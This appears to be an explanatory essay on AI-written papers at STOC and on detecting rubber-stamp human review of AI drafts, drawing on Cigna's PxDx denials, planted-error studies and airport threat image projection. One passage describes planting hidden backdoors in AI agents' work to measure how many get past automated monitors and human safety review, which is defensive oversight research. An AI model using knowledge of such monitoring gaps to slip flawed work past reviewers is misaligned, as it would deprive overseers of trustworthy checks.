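The second rule lets reviewers see authors' names again, which STOC had hidden since 2023. The algorithms conference SODA kept its 2027 submissions anonymous, so Kretschmer, who reviewed for it, could only guess that the poor AI-written papers came from a mix of cranks, irresponsible researchers and AI companies testing their models. STOC's call for papers also requires every author to be human, which rules out bylines like "OpenAI" and "Claude".

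The cap of five submissions per author limits the most prolific authors, and at least one researcher appears on five papers. But the cap doesn't limit a thousand newcomers who each send one paper, and nobody knows how many more papers prolific authors would have sent without it. It could also encourage hidden authorship. A professor with seven papers could leave her name off two of them and become a ghost author, and someone with ten AI-written papers could persuade a friend to sign five.

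The committee expects reviewers to judge papers themselves and to state in each review how they used an AI model. It suggests that every paper include a paragraph on AI use, even if only to say that there was none. The call for papers, however, exempts minor copy-editing from disclosure. Fortnow would require a statement from everyone (*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

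### What a prepared talk can show

Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that STOC has asked authors for videos since 2020, originally because of COVID. Those videos let people watch talks without travelling. The videos for STOC 2027 are private, and reviewers can use them when deciding whether to accept a paper.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen and talk for 20 to 30 minutes about the problem, its context, the ideas behind the proof and the hardest steps. AI may help with the slides, the organisation and the editing, but an author must present. The video may not correct an error or supply a missing proof. The committee treats a paper as withdrawn if its video does not arrive by 16 November, two weeks after the paper deadline.

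Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper "solely due to the quality of the talk". This is in tension with the committee's assurance that it is mainly evaluating the paper. The committee expects the videos to be most useful when reviewers suspect that AI wrote a paper and that its authors don't understand it well enough to present it.

An author could read out a script that a model wrote, which would be about 3,250 words for a 25-minute talk at 130 words a minute. Fortnow thinks that viewers would easily spot such a script, and that generating a convincing video of the author would cost too much for now. He seems optimistic about spotting scripts, because honest speakers also use notes and anyone can record several takes. Still, a person who rehearses a script until it sounds natural will probably learn something about the paper. That would be an improvement for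 someone like the invented Dr Cole, who skimmed her AI-written paper and submitted it, even if she learned it only in the two weeks after submitting.

A prepared talk also lets the author choose what to explain. An author who understands 70% of the steps in a proof can make a video that covers only those steps. If an examiner asks about five steps at random, the chance that this author can explain all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. For an author who understands 95% of the steps, the chance is about 77%, so examiners should not expect perfection even from a good author.

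Live questioning is therefore the better test, and it need not take too much time. Two examiners who spent 15 minutes on each of the 1,665 papers would need a total of about 830 hours, roughly what one person would need to watch every video if each ran the full half hour. If they questioned authors only about papers they were otherwise ready to accept, 300 papers would take 150 hours. Scheduling calls across several continents would be a nuisance. An author could also read a model's answers from a second screen, but a follow-up question is harder to prepare for than a recording.

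Only one author has to present, so even a perfect test of the speaker would not show whether the other authors understand the paper. On a paper with five authors, the other four could be guest authors who do not understand it.

The method would also work less well in medicine. A STOC paper has to contain complete proofs, so an author who understands all of it has examined the evidence. Dr Hale could give a confident talk based on the company's tables and still not know about the patients who fainted.

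### When a computer has checked the proof

The case for testing authors looks weaker if a computer has verified every step of a proof, because the theorem is then true no matter who signs it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. The human-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages written over decades, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and does not consider this necessarily a flaw.

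Nguyen was responding to a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, describes the declaration as a sign that many mathematicians are increasingly alarmed by how far the technology industry's aims differ from their own.

Nguyen's point is a good reason not to reject a machine-checked theorem, but a weaker reason to give its signer a conference talk. Even if many people share the work of interpreting a result, someone has to do it, and an audience that travels to Atlanta can reasonably expect the speaker to have done some of it. A proof checker also does not assess whether a problem is worth solving or how a result relates to earlier work, both of which STOC asks authors to cover in the video. An author who has only prompted a model is likely to be weakest on these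 points. It would make sense to publish such a theorem in an archive, with a clear account of who checked what, and to reserve the talks for people who can explain their results.

*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes that researchers submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length that software can verify. Human reviewers would use the brief to judge whether the project was worthwhile, and models would check the rest. Kostakos argues that polished prose used to be evidence of months of effort, and that reviewers should now mostly ignore it. STOC's committee, by contrast, gives substantial weight to clear exposition.

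The proposal would save reviewers a lot of reading and let them focus on what a proof checker can't assess. But a model can write a persuasive brief as easily as a persuasive paper, so reviewers would learn whether the project was worthwhile without learning whether the person who submitted it knew why.

A related weakness is that STOC's reviewers need to read only the abstract and the first twelve pages. SODA had a similar limit, and experts there missed the empty proofs in the AI-written paper that Kretschmer described. STOC's reviewers may use AI to check the later pages, which could catch more such papers than the video does.

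### Who the rules could hurt

Fortnow worries that reviewers will mark down people who aren't native speakers of English, and that seeing the authors may strengthen unconscious biases. The committee says that production quality will not count, but it doesn't say the same about accents or hesitant delivery. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, and they have to judge for themselves what makes a talk poor. Authors with a speech disability or severe anxiety could also be at a disadvantage, although anyone can email the committee's chair to ask for an exception.

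People without a famous name or university have lost the partial protection that anonymous review gave them. The cap may hurt students whose adviser is already on five papers, because they would have to leave the adviser off the byline or submit elsewhere. Public posting is a risk for anyone with a promising but incomplete result. Fortnow explains that authors could previously submit early results and extend them before publication, because reviewers were not supposed to build on work they were judging. Now some may hold their papers back or use AI to finish the extensions sooner.

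The video also takes time. Huiberts spends half a week on each one, but enjoys making them and adds animations, while STOC accepts a plain screen recording. If a recording takes half a day, videos for 1,665 papers would take more than 800 working days, most of them presumably spent by people who already understand their papers.

Reviewers could reduce the harm by responding to a weak video with questions for the author instead of rejecting the paper. The author could answer in writing or on a call, which would give a reviewer who had mistaken nerves for ignorance a chance to notice the mistake.

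### Reviewers who decline AI-written prose

Jessica Hullman of Northwestern University and Auyon Siddiq of UCLA maintain the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* (2026), a public statement for reviewers who would rather not spend time on doubtful papers at all. Reviewers who adopt it decline to review a paper if its prose appears to be mostly AI-generated.

Reviewers ordinarily assume that authors chose their claims deliberately and are ready to defend them. Hullman and Siddiq argue that this assumption has less basis if a model wrote most of the text. In their view, reviewers may save their effort for authors who are more clearly involved, because they work for free and have more papers to choose from than ever.

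Prose is a poor guide to an author's involvement, though. Dr Amara, who ran her own study and had a model polish her English, might lose a reviewer, while Cole could tell the model to make its prose sound less like AI. DesignWrite's papers would have passed easily, because people wrote them. Hullman and Siddiq acknowledge that the signal is imperfect and say that nobody should accept or reject a manuscript on this evidence alone. They don't specify how reviewers should recognise AI prose, and they warn against uploading confidential manuscripts to outside detection services.

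A refusal to review does less damage than a rejection, because the editor can ask someone else. But the paper may then go to a reviewer who cares less about whether its authors understand it. Hullman and Siddiq suggest declining with a short reply that mentions the commitment but gives no evidence about the paper, so a wrongly suspected author has nothing to answer. They present the commitment as a stopgap to push journals and conferences to find better assurance that authors understand their papers before sending them out for review, as STOC is trying to do with its video.

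### Hiring people on fewer papers

Researchers submit so many papers partly because universities reward them for it. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) repeats the saying that "Deans can't read but they can count", and adds that computer scientists too often count papers as well. The post quotes a statement in which a group of theory faculty recommends that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. The group also recommends that committees test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands those works, for example in a "chalk talk" at a blackboard or in longer interviews about the mathematics.

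Similar limits already exist in Europe. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many hiring committees there ask each applicant for three papers, and that German and Dutch funding agencies also judge applicants on a few publications. Applicants for those jobs and grants therefore have little reason to write papers just to raise their count.

Counting only a few papers towards a job probably addresses the cause of the flood of submissions better than a conference's cap does. If four conferences a year each allowed five submissions, a researcher could still send 20 papers, but if only three counted towards a job, most of the 20 would not help them get one. A department that interviews half a dozen people also has time to question them live, which STOC would struggle to arrange. Leef (2026), in *Let's Bring Back the Quodlibet*, wants universities to go further and replace written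 work with an oral examination, which seems excessive when a committee can examine candidates on what they have written.

Limiting the number of papers does not make the remaining ones easier to judge. Theoretical computer scientists list authors alphabetically, so a byline does not show who did most of the work. Fortnow expects candidates to word their AI disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once committees use them in hiring, and notes that AI now seems to write many recommendation letters too. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their research and what they contributed, but suspects that departments would feel queasy about it. Committees may also reward access to expensive models. A candidate with three superb AI-assisted results could look better than one with three good results of her own, unless the interview shows who can explain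 their results.

### Early results

It is too early to know whether the videos helped, because the committee will not tell authors its decisions until 1 February 2027. The count of 1,665 papers dates from before the video deadline, and the number under review may since have fallen. By early December 2026 the committee had apparently not announced how many authors failed to send a video. That figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because some authors may have dropped out after finding an error or running out of time. STOC also changed five rules at once, so their effects will be hard to separate.

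Another leading theory conference, FOCS, is already considering similar rules. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio) asks researchers whether the 2027 meeting should limit submissions, post them publicly and require videos. It also asks whether papers written with AI should be held to a different standard from papers written by humans alone. The survey is not binding and closes on 4 January, four weeks before STOC's decisions. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, Reingold (2026) agrees that the publication system needs urgent attention, but warns senior colleagues not to hope that slightly different rules will let their work stay much as it was.

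One of the survey's questions is whether a video should be a polished presentation or only a minimal proof that an author can explain the results. The second option seems better, because it would screen out authors who cannot explain their work at all, but would not rank the rest by how well they speak.

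## How to detect and prevent rubber-stamp review

STOC can ask for a half-hour video because its authors each submit only a few papers. A hospital or insurer that sends thousands of signed messages a week has to judge its reviewers by measures that are easier to collect, such as how long they took and how often they changed something. Careful and careless reviewers can get similar results on most of these measures.

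### Review time

At 240 words a minute, a 6,000-word paper takes 25 minutes to read, so a reviewer who approved it after ten minutes probably did not read all of it. If the paper has 40 references and each takes five minutes to check, one reading and all the checks would take 3 hours 45 minutes. Six hours is therefore enough for a thorough review, but it is not evidence of one, because the reviewer may have reread the paper without checking any sources or left it open on the screen during meetings.

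Short review times can also mislead, because the reviewer may have read the paper in print or needed to check only one revised paragraph. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can just wait. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe earlier attempts to make people search images more thoroughly for rare targets. Forcing searchers to wait before answering did not solve the problem, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at.

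Review time is most informative when it is too short for a real review. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, refused requests for payment through a system called PxDx. Software flagged claims in which the procedure did not match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

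Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, in a letter signed by one of its doctors. That doctor had refused 121,000 claims in two months. Reviewing them for one minute each would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Then an outside doctor read van Terheyden's medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Few patients get that far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

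In its published reply, Cigna says the story was full of errors. According to the company, PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, applies only after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles. Cigna calls it simple sorting technology, with no algorithms or AI, and says medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match.

Even if most of this is true, it doesn't answer the complaint. If the 300,000 refusals were the other 6%, the system handled about five million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million, but the dispute is about whether a doctor exercised any judgement on the claims that were refused. Matching codes may be a reasonable way to refuse a claim for a chemical peel, but then the software made the decision and the doctor's signature on the letter is misleading.

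Policyholders who sued Cigna in California in 2023 accuse it of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review", according to the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using its PxDx system. On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He let part of the case continue but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits and three plaintiffs whose insurance claims had not gone through PxDx. He did not decide whether Cigna had broken the law. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

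Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) later that month, the two sides agreed on a new timetable, under which they would argue until March 2027 about whether the remaining plaintiffs can represent a wider class of policyholders. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel suit in Connecticut seeks to cover everyone in the country whose claims went through PxDx. Cigna called it a baseless "copycat suit", Healthcare Dive reports.

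### Approval and edit rates

Comparing reviewers can help tell whether a high approval rate comes from good drafts or careless reading. Suppose an office distributes drafts at random and its reviewers reject about 10% on average. A reviewer with that rejection rate would have about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of approving 50 in a row, so a streak that long is a good reason to look at the reviewer's work. But the comparison fails if the whole office is rubber-stamping, because then nobody stands out. A reviewer who knows about the comparison can also get around it by rejecting every tenth draft without reading any of them.

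Edit rates are even easier to fake, since changing an adjective counts as an edit. They can also miss careful review. *EduPanel* (2026) tests a system of three AI agents that rate teaching videos. Experts rated the same videos, then said how far they agreed with the AI's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones, so they could to some extent tell them apart. Yet they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Someone who saw only the revisions would have concluded that the experts had hardly noticed the errors.

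### Planted errors

Planting errors avoids much of this ambiguity because the organisation knows what the reviewer should have found. Medical journals have used this method for decades to study peer review. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which researchers added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five. In a later and much larger study, a journal gave 607 reviewers clinical trial reports that each contained nine major errors. The reviewers found 2.6 on average, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. They were volunteers with relevant expertise, and many presumably read the papers, so a low score does not prove rubber-stamping. It does show how far the organisation can rely on a reviewer's approval.

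Testing one person takes more errors than managers might expect. If a reviewer catches a share *d* of errors, and each catch is independent of the others, then:

chance of missing all *k* errors = (1 − *d*)ᵏ

A reviewer who catches half of all errors will miss four in a row about 6% of the time, so missing all four does not show that the reviewer never reads. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only catch rates above about 53%. Likewise, catching all four rules out only catch rates below about 47%.

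| Planted errors | Missing all of them rules out a catch rate above | Catching all of them rules out a catch rate below |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 47% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 30 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |

In Biro and colleagues' simulation, each doctor saw only four faulty drafts, which were enough to show that the group missed most of them but too few to rank individual doctors.

The planted errors also need to be in different documents. If a manager puts ten in one paper and the reviewer doesn't open it that day, the reviewer misses all ten for the same reason, and the manager learns about only one paper. It is usually better to measure a team than one reviewer. If twenty reviewers each receive five planted errors and together catch 40 of the 100, the team's catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%.

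A reviewer who knows about the test can pass it by objecting to everything, so the organisation also has to count objections to sound drafts. The planted errors have to resemble the ones that matter. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms or test people, but a company that plants only wrong figures could give high marks to a reviewer who would not notice when a draft left out that nine patients had fainted.

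Some errors never reach a reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws, such as a backdoor hidden in code, throughout the work of their AI agents and count how many get past both automated monitors and people. It estimates that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. A hospital that plants errors only in messages selected for a second check would likewise learn nothing about the rest.

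Someone must also make sure that planted errors cannot reach the public. The safest way is to plant them in copies of old drafts and stop each copy before it leaves the organization. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when, partly because secret tests would make them distrust their employer.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have the most experience with this method. Their threat image projection software inserts fake X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into scans of real passengers' bags, typically 1–4% of them. Screeners press a button when they see a threat and immediately learn whether it was fake. In the European Union, screeners who score too low must take extra training.

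In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 fake images per screener, which means that 70% of the variation reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, which took 214 images on average.

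The scores do predict performance on real objects. Screeners who did better on the fake images also did better in the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. But screeners overall found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the fakes. One reason may be that some fakes look wrong, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible faults in about one image in six. They estimate that without badly aligned fakes, screeners would miss 12.8% of the images instead of 11.7%, so the faults make the test only slightly too easy.

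It is less certain that the fake threats make screeners better at finding real ones. They could help because people tend to miss things they rarely see, and fakes make threats seem more common. Becker and colleagues tested this with students who searched for the letter T among Ls. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that each contained a T, the students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary images, with almost no increase in false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the extra images.

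An older experiment, Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), was less encouraging. It compared planted targets with a second reader at the same workload. In the more realistic test, planted targets led people to report more real targets but also more false ones, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Neither experiment tested professional screeners or used texts. Still, if Becker and colleagues' result carries over to texts, planting misspelt drug names in messages to patients would train doctors to spot misspelt drug names, but might do little to help them catch a missed diabetic emergency.

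Airports can also test screeners far more often than publishers can test editors. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the software inserted a fake into 2.9% of bags, so a screener met 100 fakes in about 3,450 bags. At the same rate, an editor who reviews 20 articles a day would need more than eight months to see 100 planted errors, and a researcher who signs six papers a year would never see that many. An organisation can therefore use planted errors in long texts to check whether its review process works, but rarely to check whether a particular signer is doing the job.

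### Records of how a text was written

A record of the writing process can show what happened before sign-off. *HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing program that logs what the writer types, pastes and asks the built-in AI to do, and when the writer leaves the window. A reader can replay the session, and a digital signature on the resulting certificate shows whether anyone has altered its main fields. Turnitin and Grammarly sell products with some of the same features.

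In a software log of a review, the useful entries would be whether the reviewer opened the sources and whether they wrote anything of their own before seeing the AI's draft. The log would not show that someone had asked a chatbot on a phone and typed out its answer by hand, or that a reviewer had read the draft carefully on paper. An AI agent can also operate the keyboard, so Zhu and colleagues built a detector that looks for automated typing in the rhythm of the keystrokes, but it would not catch a person copying out a chatbot's text.

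Detailed logging is also a form of surveillance. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 30 people in each of three roles. Those who inspected the certificates rated them 4.36 out of 5 for fairness and trust, while the writers rated them 3.73, and some writers were uneasy about being recorded. An employer could reduce this problem by keeping the logs sealed unless someone disputes a text.

### AI-text detectors and watermarks

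A detector estimates whether an AI model wrote a finished text. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model can add as it chooses words, so that matching software can recognise the text later. Neither can show whether anyone checked the text. A perfect detector would flag the fictional Dr Berg's paper, even though he reran his AI agent's analysis and read every study it cited. It would also clear every paper that DesignWrite's human writers produced for Wyeth.

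Detectors have improved. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and a free one. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even on short passages and on text that other software had disguised. People can also be good at detecting AI writing. In another 2025 study, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked five people who often write with ChatGPT to judge 300 articles, and the majority verdict was wrong on only one. Language models have changed a lot since then, so these results may not hold for text written in late 2026.

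Zhu and colleagues are more sceptical. They cite studies in which detectors mistook the work of non-native English speakers for AI text and became unreliable on paraphrased text. Most of those studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they probably understate what the best tools can now do. But Zhu and colleagues also note that a detector cannot distinguish a person's draft that AI has polished from an AI draft that a person has edited, and better accuracy does not solve this problem. Watermarks work only if the model's maker has switched them on.

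If a detector wrongly flags even 0.5% of human writing, a journal that runs it on 10,000 human-written papers will suspect 50 innocent authors. Detectors are safer for estimating how common AI text is in a large group of documents. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The organisers could change their rules in response without accusing any particular reviewer.

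### Questioning the signer

Asking the signer a few questions can reveal more than any log. One question about what the cited cases decided would have shown that Peter LoDuca, the lawyer who signed the filing in *Mata v. Avianca*, had not read them. Good questions are about the draft itself, such as which claim is weakest, which sources the signer opened, and what they considered changing. General questions about the subject are a poor test because a specialist can answer them without having read the draft.

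Signers who expect questions about a text are more likely to read it before signing, which is most of what the organisation wants. An organisation could question signers about a random 2% of texts within a day or two of sign-off, because even careful reviewers will have forgotten details months later. At ten minutes per text, this would take about three hours for every 1,000 texts signed. The questioner should let signers look at the document while they answer, to be fair to those who are nervous or speaking a second language.

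### Giving reviewers less to review

All these checks are of little use if reviewers have no time to do better. Naito states the constraint as a formula:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

*V* is the number of texts, *L* is the time needed to review one properly, and *C* is the time reviewers have. Suppose four reviewers each have five hours a day, and a paper takes 3 hours 45 minutes to review, as in the earlier example. Together they can review five papers a day. If 15 arrive in a day, even conscientious reviewers cannot review them all properly. They can give each paper 80 minutes or leave ten unread.

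Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Naito proposes limiting how much can enter review instead. Software would estimate the burden of each submission from countable features such as pages and citations, and submissions beyond a set limit would wait. In simulations, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. But Naito assumed the growth rates and did not test the scheme at a real institution. Waiting could also harm people with urgent cases.

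There is better evidence that time pressure weakens review. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. Once promoted, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. These examiners had become more experienced, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the change.

Patent offices and conferences cannot control how much other people send them, although STOC has tried by capping submissions. A hospital or newsroom that generates its own drafts can more easily limit them to what its staff can review. A European publisher with more AI-written articles than it can review can also label the extra ones as AI-written instead of claiming that somebody reviewed them.

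### Sources, first impressions and freedom to refuse

Reviewers need access to the evidence and time to use it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written drafts, each with one wrong figure, under different limits on how many times it could look something up in the sources. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. There were only 25 faulty drafts at each limit, and a human reviewer would know some figures by heart. But a plausible wrong number looks the same as a right one, so a person who reads only the draft is in much the same position as the AI reviewer with no lookups.

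Reviewers may also do better if they form a view before they see the draft. In the human oversight procedure in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI judgement in science, the reviewer first establishes the answer independently and only then looks for where the AI's version differs. Doing this in full for every text would use up most of the time that AI saves, but a shorter version might be enough for many texts. For example, a doctor could read the patient's message and note the most dangerous possible cause before opening the draft. That takes a few seconds, and it might have helped with the draft that mistook a diabetic emergency for a stomach bug. Hospitals could test this approach with planted errors before adopting it.

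A second reviewer is a more familiar safeguard, but its results are mixed. Becker and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether a second searcher helps with rare targets, and Chen and Howe cite evidence that when one person misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. Reviewers who work differently from each other should help more, just as pooling the AI systems helped in Litvak's test, so a person and an AI checker may be a better pair than two people.

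None of this helps if reviewers are worse off for refusing to approve. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The company says they have no incentive to deny claims, but such a scorecard gives them a reason to be quick. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a study of AI-assisted social science, uses a better measure, counting it as a success when the lead researcher finds a design flaw and refuses to approve a project for publication. An employer that copied this would also need someone to recheck a sample of the rejected work, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

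### Who answers for the workload

When a bad text gets through, its signer is the obvious person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to take control. The pilots received much of the public blame.

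Elish's idea fits many signers of AI text. Yu and colleagues conclude from newsroom interviews that journalists are formally responsible for stories shaped by decisions they cannot fully see or control, such as which sources an AI tool left out. But the idea can excuse people too easily. LoDuca had the time and means to look up six court cases and did not. Elish's term applies to signers who could not have caught the error. For other signers, it is at most a reason to share the blame.

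Sharing responsibility for rubber-stamp review would mean naming whoever set the workload. At Cigna, managers' dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica article reposted by the doctors' group PNHP. Medical directors told a colleague that they could not review the cases well in that time. If a manager had to sign a statement that four minutes is enough for a proper review, regulators and courts would know whom to ask for evidence. The manager would also have a reason to time a few careful reviews before setting the target. This remedy is untested, but it would put some of the responsibility on a person who can change the conditions.

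### Can a rule requiring human review make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies government technology at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms often do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compares what 41 policies expect of human overseers with research on what people can do. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the role. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and let agencies adopt faulty systems and then blame the staff who oversee them. Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then have a say.

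The evidence on automation bias mostly supports Green's view of what overseers can do, but that doesn't make the rules useless. In the Cigna case, policyholders had a claim to bring because their health plans required a medical director to decide. Without that requirement, Cigna could have openly let the software refuse payment, and Judge Drozd would have had no plan language to hold the company to. Cigna's defence also illustrates Green's worry, since the company argued that pressing the button met the requirement. Such a rule seems to protect people only if courts and regulators reject that reading. The European Commission does so at least on paper, since its guidelines on AI text exclude cursory approval.

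People can also review well under the right conditions. The outside doctor who overturned Cigna's refusal of van Terheyden's claim had his medical record and did not work for the company. Green's critics could fairly say that the remedy is to give more reviewers the same information and independence. Green could reply that organisations rarely do so unless forced to, and that a rule requiring only "human review" lets them avoid the expense.

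Another objection is that nominal review may be acceptable if AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. Naito answers that what matters is the total number of serious failures, which can rise if the volume of text grows faster than the error rate falls. For instance, if the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% while an office's output grows from 10,000 to 50,000 texts a year, the number of faulty texts rises from 100 to 250. The objection is stronger when the volume is fixed, as with patients' questions. But an organisation that relies on the quality of its drafts should say so, and not present a signature as proof that somebody checked.

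Green's demand for evidence is the most useful part of his proposal, and planted errors are a practical way to meet it. Before a hospital tells patients that doctors review every AI-drafted message, it could put 100 faulty drafts through its normal review process and publish how many the doctors stopped.
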